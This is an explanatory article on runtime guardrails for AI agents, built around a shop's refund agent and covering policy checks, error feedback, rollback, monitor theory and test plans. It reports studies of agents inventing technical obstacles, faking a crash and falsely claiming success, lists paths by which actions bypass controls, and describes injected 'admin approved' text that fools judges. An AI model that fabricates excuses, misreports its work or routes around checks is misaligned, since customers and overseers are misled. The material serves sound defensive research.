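An empty result is the worst of these messages because it looks the same to the model as a successful refund, so the model may tell the customer that the money is on its way. "Not executed" is better, but it doesn't give the reason, so the model may try to refund 45 euros again. Hiding the reason makes most sense when the runtime has flagged a possible attack, since a detailed error shows an attacker where the limits are.

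If the error states the rule, the model can request 40 euros and explain why the postage is missing. *AgentVisor* (2026) adds the conditions a new call must meet and the goal the agent may still pursue. It executes the corrected call immediately, but for payments the runtime should check the second call like the first. When no version of a request is acceptable, *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a separate message that tells the model to stop calling tools and explain why. The runtime must still refuse any further calls.

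In an automatic repair, the runtime lowers the amount to 40 euros and pays it. Unless the runtime also reports the change to the model, the reply to the customer will probably still give the amount as 45 euros. A repair can also follow every rule and still be wrong. If the agent had entered the wrong order number, lowering the amount would produce a permitted refund on the wrong order.

A safe substitute is an action the developer chose in advance to replace the blocked one, such as sending the claim form, but the customer may still be waiting for the undisputed 40 euros. For text, *RAIL Guard* (2026) uses a separate safety-tuned model to rewrite outputs that score too low. The new version may be harmless but leave out what the customer needed to know.

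Escalation suits the postage case because an employee can grant an exception. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a system that lets the agent correct a call a limited number of times. After that, it blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including the earlier feedback. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Escalation fails if nobody answers or if the employee approves without reading, as people often do.

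Ending the run is the safest response to a suspected attack, but it is also the harshest way to handle an honest mistake. The model gets no further turn, so ordinary software has to tell the customer what happened. For this refund, the shop should first return the error to the model, then involve an employee if the customer still wants the postage.

### LEANGUARD: feedback compared with a bare refusal

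In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps. Their system checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports computer-verified proofs. The model outputs an ordinary tool call and writes no Lean. LEANGUARD gathers the relevant facts from the database and its own log of earlier events. It never treats text in a tool's result as evidence, so a delivery note claiming that the customer has approved a payment does not count as approval.

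A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. Let *P*, *R* and *F* be the sets of each that apply to a call *c*. Then

$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigl(\exists p \in P: p(c)\bigr) \land \bigl(\forall r \in R: r(c)\bigr) \land \bigl(\forall f \in F: \neg f(c)\bigr) \land \text{no errors}$$

A call is allowed only if at least one permit rule covers it, every requirement holds, no forbid rule applies, and the evaluation finishes without errors. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for instance by requiring that the agent has already looked up this order. A customer's confirmation covers one exact call and can be used only once.

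The test used 278 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters attempted each task without the check, with bare refusals, and with feedback that included the violated rule and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| Result | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
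|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros follow from LEANGUARD's design, since it runs only calls the policy allows. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs (2%). The true number may be higher, because Sankar and colleagues found these calls by replaying the logs, which didn't show whether customers had confirmed.

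Task success fell significantly with bare refusals (p = 0.007) but not with feedback (p = 0.21), though the check may still reduce success when it gives feedback. In the retail tasks, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, and gains of about 2.5 percentage points in each of the other two domains offset less than half of that loss. Part of the loss may come from a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 refusals.

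Feedback made agents less likely to repeat a refused call. After a bare refusal, 30% of their next attempts at the action were the same call, compared with 22% after feedback. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% with feedback. Both shares are low partly because some refused calls had no valid correction. Of 1,613 policy refusals, 153 were for actions the policy ruled out and 191 were for actions the agent had already completed.

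LEANGUARD can also search for a correction without involving the model. It tries up to 32 edits of the refused call, in order of preference, and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent requests another 70, the search can lower the request to 40. Someone has to define in advance which edits preserve the customer's intent.

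Only 252 of the 1,613 refusals were due to the values in the call, the kind of fault an edit can fix. The search found a proved repair for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method. But Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Agents that find the right correction are probably also better at the rest of the task, so supplying the repair might help less than this difference suggests.

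### What the proof guarantees

The central theorem is that LEANGUARD allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy, according to a separate formal definition of what the policy language means. The theorem rules out bugs in how LEANGUARD evaluates the policy, such as mishandling the order of two events, but not mistakes in the policy itself. If the shop's developer types a limit of 400 euros instead of 40, LEANGUARD will enforce the 400-euro limit.

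The guarantee also requires that the database facts are accurate and that every consequential call goes through the check. The theorem doesn't cover the step that turns a customer's chat messages into a record of consent. A language model helped draft the experiment's 45 rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them by hand, but the proofs can't detect a requirement that the rules omit.

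The Lean policy left out some requirements, such as a limit on the total mobile data a customer could add. A model judge found a breach of the written policy in 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with feedback. The judge was sometimes wrong, but some of the breaches involved requirements missing from the Lean policy.

A second test, on a benchmark of attacks called DTap, shows that the check's effect depends heavily on the policy. Attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly succeeded 57.9% of the time without the check and 5.9% with it. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the policy gave agents no permission to change records. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely needed such changes, success stayed at about 75%. A similar policy in the shop would block all refunds, both fraudulent and honest.

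### Agents that invent obstacles

After a refusal, the agent has to tell the customer something. In a June 2026 study from J.P. Morgan, *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo examined what happens when an agent's instructions leave it no honest explanation. They gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee whose software blocked the customer's main request, while a second model played the increasingly frustrated customer. They then gradually ruled out honest replies, for instance by forbidding the agent to step out of its role.

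Under enough pressure, the agent invented technical obstacles. It told one customer that a hand-off between two computer systems was taking longer than expected, though its instructions mentioned no such systems. Rodríguez and colleagues used text patterns and model classifiers to identify these inventions. The inventions appeared in 6 of 8 long sessions, in 1 to 30 of each session's 60 turns. None appeared in the 360 turns at the lowest levels of pressure, where the agent could still reply honestly.

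The title refers to an earlier incident in which a banking agent seemed to fake a crash. After a user threatened it, the agent produced error messages, then resumed normal work. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the system had no such errors. But they saw this only once, in an uncontrolled test, and it didn't recur in the experiments.

The study is weak evidence about how often agents do this in ordinary use, because it tested one old model under constraints designed to rule out any honest reply. Some prompts also hinted at such excuses or contained fragments of error messages, so the paper's word "spontaneous" is too strong for some of the results. But the hints did not produce excuses when honest replies were still possible, which suggests that the lack of an honest option mattered more.

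A shop could create a milder version of this situation by telling its agent to be helpful, never to discuss its rules and never to transfer a customer. It can avoid this by letting the agent say "I can't refund the postage, but a colleague can look at it". At one of the levels where the other agents in the study made things up, a simulated compliance officer didn't, apparently because its formal role let it reply honestly that it wasn't authorised to comment.

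### Checking claims that the work is done

False claims of success are better documented than invented obstacles. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of eight models on τ²-bench. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed success. For example, an agent might say it had processed a refund when the database had no record of one. The share was only 3% in telecom, possibly because the simulated customers there could check the result themselves, although telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

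A second model that reads the conversation catches these claims poorly. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83, but it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work.

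Checking each action isn't enough either, because every action can succeed while the task fails. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but had uploaded to the wrong branch, so the request it was supposed to update stayed unchanged. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. In another test, telling the agent when actions failed reduced false claims of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed attempts.

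The runtime should therefore compare the agent's claim with the state of the system. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker receives the original task and access to the machine. It has to find the real result, such as the saved spreadsheet or the calendar entry, and can send the agent back up to three times. The checker is itself a model, but it never sees the agent's own account of its work, so a confident summary can't mislead it.

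Before the agent emails a customer that 40 euros have been refunded, the shop's runtime can use ordinary code to check the payment system for a 40-euro refund on order 4417. The log of tool calls is weaker evidence, because the payment system may accept a request and reject it a minute later.

### When the check itself times out

If the filter for outgoing emails doesn't respond, a runtime that fails closed holds the email, while one that fails open sends it unchecked.

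Let *p* be the probability that the action is bad, *H* the harm if a bad action goes through, and *C* the cost of stopping a good one. Failing closed is better when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If 1% of emails are bad, failing closed when a check times out is worthwhile only if sending a bad email does more than 99 times as much harm as delaying a good one. An email that reveals another customer's home address probably does that much harm, but a slightly rude answer about opening hours doesn't. The share of bad emails may be much higher than usual during a timeout, however, because an attacker can cause one, for example by sending an extremely long message. Checks against attacks should therefore fail closed even if attacks are normally rare.

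Failing open is defensible when the possible damage is small and easy to correct. The shop could answer questions about its products while the off-topic filter is down, but it should not run `look_up_order` without checking that the order belongs to the customer. If the fraud service is down, the runtime can take a middle course by permitting refunds up to 20 euros and queuing the rest until the service returns.

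The runtime has to make this choice, because the model may continue anyway. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that agents went ahead without a required protection in 41 of 249 runs where the protective step had failed.

A rule can also fail open by accident. Suppose the shop's policy refuses a refund if the customer's record has a fraud flag. If the record is missing, code that doesn't check for this will find no flag and issue the refund. LEANGUARD avoids this by treating missing data as an error and refusing the call. This also means that software faults can cause refusals. On τ²-bench, a fault in how the connecting software handled prices stopped 72 calls.

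### Undoing a half-finished task

Ending a run doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent handles a damaged order in five steps: it reserves a replacement, creates a return label, emails the label to the customer, refunds the postage and closes the ticket. The runtime refuses the fourth step and ends the run.

| Completed step | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
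| Reserve a replacement | Release the item | Usually nothing |
| Create a return label | Cancel the label | A cancelled label in the records |
| Email the label | Send a correction | The customer may have read the first email or posted the parcel |

The runtime should undo the steps in reverse order. If it cancelled the label before sending the correction, the customer might try to use the cancelled label. Database researchers call a sequence in which every step has a compensating step a saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a model writes the compensating steps when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails.

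Building the reversal into each tool is safer. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool saves the information needed to undo an action before taking it, because an action such as deleting a database would destroy that information. The tool also includes a separate script that restores the earlier state. This design can't reverse payments or external emails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires the policy to explicitly permit such actions.

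*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. The runtime needs a complete record of that state and the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The emailed label fails the third condition. Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 agent tools. Of the 203 rated above the lowest class, 115 were in the highest, which includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These ratings are rough. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only about half of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were higher.

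An undo can also do damage. If the agent edits a customer's file, an employee adds a note, and the runtime then restores its saved copy, the note disappears. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with text files and a database. A safer procedure restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise merges the changes or asks a person.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's conversation to an earlier point doesn't reverse actions taken outside it. If the runtime goes back to a point before a refund, the model has no record of the refund and may issue it again. The runtime therefore needs a log outside the conversation. LEANGUARD records each permitted call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, for instance because the connection failed, LEANGUARD keeps the record and doesn't retry automatically.

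In the shop's case, the runtime should probably keep the first three steps and pass the postage to an employee, because the customer still needs the replacement and the label. Undoing those steps would make sense if the refusal was due to suspected fraud. In that case, the employee needs to know which steps can't be reversed, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks them.

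The runtime can prevent many half-finished tasks by testing the rules for all five steps before it runs the first, but it must test each step again just before running it. Steps that are hard to reverse should come as late as possible. Developers will probably have to build much of this themselves, since *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

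## How well a set of guardrails works together

The shop's refund rule can only stop refunds that go through `issue_refund`. If the agent can also run a program that contacts the payment system directly, the rule doesn't apply to refunds made that way. The shop should therefore find out which actions its guardrails check before measuring how accurate the guardrails are.

### Actions that no check inspects

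*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes software that measures how well a set of guardrails works together. The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Some are tool calls, which may travel over a network or stay on one machine. On other paths, a function opens its own network connection, a command leaves a program running after the tool call has ended, or the agent gives the computer's scheduler a task to run later.

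An action counts as "checked" if it passes through the control, and as "prevented" if something else, such as a network filter, blocks its route. It counts as "bypassed" if it takes effect without passing through the control. "Checked" doesn't mean that the control made the right decision.

The measurement has two stages. The first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths the control can check. The second replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent runtime, without a language model, so that every run contains the same actions. Before counting begins, the software attempts an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control blocks it. Without this test, a control that was still starting up would appear to miss every action.

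During the run, a separate sensor records activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system that programs go through to reach files and networks. The software compares this record with the control's log. If the log contains a denial but the sensor recorded the action's effect, the denial doesn't count.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight were direct network connections, file writes, program starts and attempts to read credentials, all outside the tool-call channels.

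| Where the control sits | Paths it should always check, of 15 | Actions it checked in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls over HTTP | 1 | HTTP tool calls only |
| Same gateway, other network traffic blocked | 1 | HTTP tool calls only (the filter prevented 2 others) |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | 3 | All 7 tool calls (the filter prevented 2 others) |
| Inside the runtime, with or without a gateway | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
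| In the kernel | 13 | 7 of the 8 other actions, but no tool calls |

Most of the tests used a runtime called Pi. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was a research system called ActPlane. Toyoda and colleagues also tested a second gateway, agentgateway, in the simplest layout. In that layout, a second runtime, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi.

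Combining a gateway with permission checks inside the runtime still left eight of the 15 actions unchecked, because it gave the controls more information about each tool call but didn't cover any new paths. ActPlane's results were almost the reverse, so adding it to the other controls should have raised the total to 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this. The remaining action sent a type of network message that ActPlane doesn't yet intercept. A kernel control can't replace the refund rule, because it can identify a file or network address but not the customer or the price of an order.

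These shares describe a test workload, not what agents usually do. The workload used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from reasoning about the designs. Some of that reasoning is doubtful. For example, the paper says that checks inside the runtime miss Claude Code's file-editing tools, but it also describes one such check inspecting a file read. The test also doesn't measure whether the controls would stop an attacker, because the policies permitted most of the actions.

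Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, mostly from their documentation, and found that most fall into categories with narrow coverage. The shop can compensate by keeping the payment key away from the agent and blocking every network address its tools don't need. It also has to check transfers between agents, where some checks silently stop applying.

### Thirty checks and two filters

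Suppose a refund takes six steps and the runtime performs five checks at each. If every check wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions, and the errors are independent, the share of acceptable runs with at least one wrongful block is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{30} \approx 26\%$$

To keep the share of runs with a false positive below 5%, 30 independent checks would each need a false positive rate of about 0.17%. But errors are rarely independent. If each check had a 1% false positive rate, 1% of runs would be affected if all 30 checks flagged the same unusual runs, and 30% if no two flagged the same run. The model may recover from a wrongful block by correcting the call, but this takes at least one more round.

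Suppose two content filters each miss 10% of bad messages. Of 1,000 bad messages, the first misses 100. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those, so the pair misses 1%. But if both tend to miss the same kinds of messages, such as insults in Turkish, the second may miss all 100, and the pair still misses 10%.

The effect of a second filter also depends on whether one flag is enough to block a message. In the table, each filter alone wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable messages. The ranges in brackets cover every possible relationship between the filters' errors.

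| Rule | Bad messages missed | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 1% (0% to 10%) | 2% (1% to 2%) |
| Block only if both flag | 19% (10% to 20%) | 0.01% (0% to 1%) |

Two filters based on the same model, or trained on similar data, probably make many of the same errors. For instance, all three checks in *GuardianAgentBench* run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rule that compares an email's recipient with the order uses different information from a guard model that reads the text, so the two are less likely to fail together. A developer can measure the overlap by testing the second filter on only the bad messages that the first one missed. If the first filter misses 100 of 1,000 bad messages and the second misses 60 of those 100, the pair misses 6%.

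### Delay, cost and the order of checks

Checks also take time. Let *c* be the delay or price of a check, and *p* the share of actions it stops. If check A runs first and B runs only on what A lets through, the average cost is *c<sub>A</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*)*c<sub>B</sub>*. The reverse order costs *c<sub>B</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>B</sub>*)*c<sub>A</sub>*. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when

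$$\frac{c_A}{p_A} < \frac{c_B}{p_B}$$

For a longer list, the runtime should sort the checks by *c*/*p* from lowest to highest, because swapping any two adjacent checks that are out of order lowers the cost. This assumes that the share a check stops doesn't depend on which checks ran before it. The table applies the rule to outgoing emails, with invented shares.

| Check | Delay | Emails stopped | Delay per email stopped |
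|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient matches the order | 0.001 s | 1% | 0.1 s |
| Guard model for private data | 0.19 s | 3% | 6.3 s |
| Judge for promises the shop never made | 1.3 s | 5% | 26 s |

The average delay is 1.44 seconds in this order and 1.48 seconds in the reverse order. The difference is small because most emails are acceptable and have to pass all three checks anyway. Running the checks in parallel would cut the average delay to 1.3 seconds. Skipping the judge for emails that only confirm a delivery would cut it much more, to 0.81 seconds if these make up half of all emails.

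Checks also cost money. A judge that reads 3,000 tokens at each of ten checks adds 30,000 tokens to a refund run that normally reads 27,000. The judge therefore makes sense for large refunds and unusual emails, but probably not for every product question.

Some checks need a fixed place in the order, however slow or expensive they are to run. For example, a check that rewrites an email has to run before the checks that inspect the final text.

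### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied the limits of such checks long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violation occurs at a definite step and cannot be undone by anything the program does afterwards.

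One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows every action, and switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file. After that, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. The shop's rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it works the same way.

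A monitor can enforce a limit of ten steps by stopping the agent before the eleventh. It can't guarantee an answer within a minute, because the minute will still run out if it stops the agent. It also can't enforce a rule that every customer owed a refund eventually gets one, because an unpaid refund might always be paid later.

A monitor also cannot enforce rules about what an outsider can infer, because they depend on comparing one run with other possible runs. It can only enforce a stricter rule that has the desired effect, such as sending no email after opening another customer's file, which would also block some harmless emails.

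Several monitors together enforce all their rules, so the shop can write and test each rule separately. Schneider's proof assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. A rule about sending messages fails if the program can send one in a way the rule's author overlooked, and guardscope found this kind of gap.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes how Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory from Schneider's monitors, which can only stop a program, to monitors that can also insert or suppress actions. A monitor that can hold back actions can enforce rules that Schneider's can't, such as a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. It holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both.

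### What changes when the program is an agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines four ways in which agents differ from the programs in this theory: some checks rely on fallible judgment, many actions are irreversible, the data are unbounded, and attackers can write some of the text the agent reads. No single theorem in the paper covers all four, so each guarantee holds only under its own conditions.

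Holding actions back gives a check no advantage when the actions are irreversible. If the check has to decide on a payment immediately, it must do so before it's clear whether a confirmation email will follow. The confirmation may never come if the check allows the payment, but blocking the payment may stop a run that would have followed the rule. The shop can avoid the problem by putting both steps in one tool, so that `issue_refund` queues the confirmation email before it pays.

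Ray proves that, for rules that need only exact facts, a check before each action can enforce the safety properties for which it can keep the necessary records, and no others. Letting the check rewrite actions doesn't enable it to enforce more properties. Like LEANGUARD's guarantee, this one assumes accurate facts and complete coverage.

Unbounded data make policies harder to analyse. A developer might want software to check whether a policy can ever block anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no program can do this for every policy if policies may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Such counters can simulate any computer program, so the check would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The runtime can still enforce these policies one action at a time.

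The question can be answered if counters only go up, each counter is compared only with a fixed number, and each customer has their own counters. A daily refund limit per customer meets these conditions, and so does a ban on emails after a customer withdraws consent. A rule that refunds may not exceed the customer's total purchases doesn't, because it compares two counters. The shop's rolling 24-hour limit probably doesn't either, because its total falls as old refunds drop out.

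Ray offers a statistical guarantee for judges that make mistakes. The developer collects known violations and sets the judge's threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the collected ones. It applies on average over many runs and many possible collections, so it doesn't cover each individual run. A threshold that blocks everything would also satisfy it.

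In Ray's test of 23 judges on 132 short texts, every judge blocked everything when the target miss rate was 5%. With *n* known violations, the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19. Ray had 35 and split them in half, which left too few, so the result isn't evidence that the judges were bad. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable texts.

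Long runs need far more data. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below 5% over 30 steps, the simplest version of the method divides the 5% evenly among the steps, which allows each step a miss rate of only 0.17%. It would take 599 known violations to set a threshold that strict. Setting the threshold on whole recorded runs avoids this division, but those runs must then resemble future ones.

Attackers can remove the required resemblance by changing the text the judge reads. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

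Information about where an instruction came from may help a judge model rate the risk of a tool call. Ray made pairs of identical tool calls in which the instruction came either from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the call as riskier when the instruction came from a tool's output in about 97% of pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 56%, barely better than guessing.

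### Why unguarded runs can mislead

A shop might test its new checks on last year's logs by counting the bad refunds they would have stopped and the good ones they would have blocked. But an agent takes another step after a check blocks it, and the logs don't show what that step would have been.

Ray uses two imaginary agents to prove that this can matter. They behave identically as long as the check allows everything. After a block, one stops safely, while the other may try another forbidden action. Their unguarded logs are the same, so the developer cannot tell from those logs which agent the shop has.

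Ray then ran a small agent with and without checks on 389 attack tasks. With a strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check, and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a check as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the same agent can behave differently when it repeats a task. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested another check on airline customer service tasks. Ten runs that passed without the check failed when repeated with it, but in six of those failures the check had not refused anything. Comparisons therefore need repeated runs both with and without the check.

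### Tests of guarded agents as whole systems

A blocking rate on its own is nearly meaningless. The filter in the earlier base-rate example flagged 293 of 10,000 messages, including 95 of the 100 bad ones. A program that blocked 293 messages at random would have the same blocking rate but catch only about three of the bad ones. A check that blocks everything lets no attack through, but it also makes the agent useless. If the rate falls, the agent may have improved, or its actions may have moved to a path that no check covers.

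A useful test therefore measures unsafe actions, completed tasks and wrongful blocks for the same system. The table shows results with and without guardrails. Ray's figures come from 949 runs per condition.

| Guardrail | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, strict judge | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% | 78% of all calls |
| Ray, lenient judge | 4.7% → 3.2% | 25.4% → 24.3% | 12% of all calls |
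| *RAIL Guard*, check before each action | 10.6% → about 7% | 34% to 38% throughout | 2.2% of acceptable calls |

Ray's strict judge prevented nearly all the attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. The lenient judge's effect on attacks was too small to be statistically significant. *RAIL Guard* had little effect on completed tasks but did not block about two thirds of the unsafe actions.

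When guardrails wrongly block harmless tasks, agents usually complete fewer of them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that plan physical actions. Without guardrails, the agent completed 61.9% of harmless tasks. When Llama Guard checked the agent's input, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of these tasks, and completion fell to 59.2%. When EMBGuard checked the agent's plan, it wrongly flagged 26.8%, and completion fell to 45.2%. Llama Guard made the agent slightly faster in one setting, probably because blocked tasks end early, so a shorter average delay isn't always an improvement.

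Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that use a model to forecast an action's consequences. In one version the agent could ignore the forecast, and in another the runtime blocked actions forecast to be dangerous. The table compares the blocking version with an agent given no forecast on office tasks, using scores from 0 to 100.

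| Model | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Blocking improved the safety score of every model here, though the paper's title somewhat obscures this. The title fits the other results better. Optional forecasts lowered the safety score of two models, and blocking raised the share of household tasks completed safely for only one of the four models.

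Blocking used many more tokens than running without a forecast in every setting, including 6.3 times as many on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider. A prompt that uses far fewer tokens might achieve that.

A guardrail can also cause new harm. In *AgentGuard* (2026), human reviewers compared a coding agent with and without a guardrail across 300 runs. The guardrail prevented harmful behaviour in 129 runs and introduced new harmful behaviour in 7. Another 25 runs lost only harmless work. The paper counts the 7 and the 25 as adverse effects, but 29 of the 129 runs in which the guardrail prevented harm also lost some harmless work.

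*GuardianAgentBench* has the most encouraging result. With its three checks, 30 of the 151 tasks that had failed succeeded, and only 2 of the 429 that had passed failed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the test scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, so the checks may have partly steered the agent towards what the grader preferred. Some failed tasks might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any check. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

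Some studies test the guardrail without letting the agent continue. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a trained guard cut the share of policy violations that got through to about 8%, but it judged a fixed set of proposed calls. As the paper points out, allowing a correct call doesn't mean the agent completes the task.

### A test plan for the support agent

The shop can test its guardrails in two rounds. In the first, a script replaces the model and makes exactly the requests below, so a failure points to the runtime rather than to variation in the model's output.

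| Part under test | What the script does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Requests a refund of "full price" | An error, and no payment |
| Content filter | Drafts an email with another customer's address | The email stays unsent |
| Iterations | Keeps calling `look_up_order` while the database is down | The run ends at its cap, and the customer gets an honest message |
| Tools | Requests 900 euros on a 40-euro order, then three refunds of 90 euros on three 95-euro orders | The 900 euros and the third 90 euros are refused |
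| Other agents | Asks the billing agent to credit the refused 900 euros to an invoice | No credit |
| Gap between tools and system | Contacts the payment system from a separate program | No connection and no usable key |
| Gap between checks | Sends two refund requests at once that together exceed the daily limit | Only one payment |
| Gap at a transfer | Hands a customer who isn't logged in to the billing agent | The billing tools refuse |
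| Failed check | Switches off the email filter, then sends an email | The runtime holds the email |
| False claim | Reports a refund that the payment system rejected | The message stays unsent |

Tests need a similar permitted request for each forbidden one, such as a correct 40-euro refund or an email to the customer's own address. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Sankar and colleagues used for LEANGUARD. Of these tasks, 24 require a refusal and 26 require an action, so a check that blocks everything would fail more than half of them.

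The tester should look for the results in the payment system and the outgoing mail. As in guardscope, the guardrail's own log isn't enough, because it doesn't record actions that bypassed the guardrail.

In the second round, the real model handles a few hundred past tickets and a set of attacks, using test accounts instead of real money. It does each task several times with the guardrails and several times without them. The shop then compares how many unsafe actions took effect, how many tasks the agent completed, how many acceptable actions the guardrails blocked, how long each run took and how much it cost. Even if none of 300 attacks led to an unsafe payment, the true rate could plausibly be about 1%, so the fixed limits on refunds should stay in place however good the results look.
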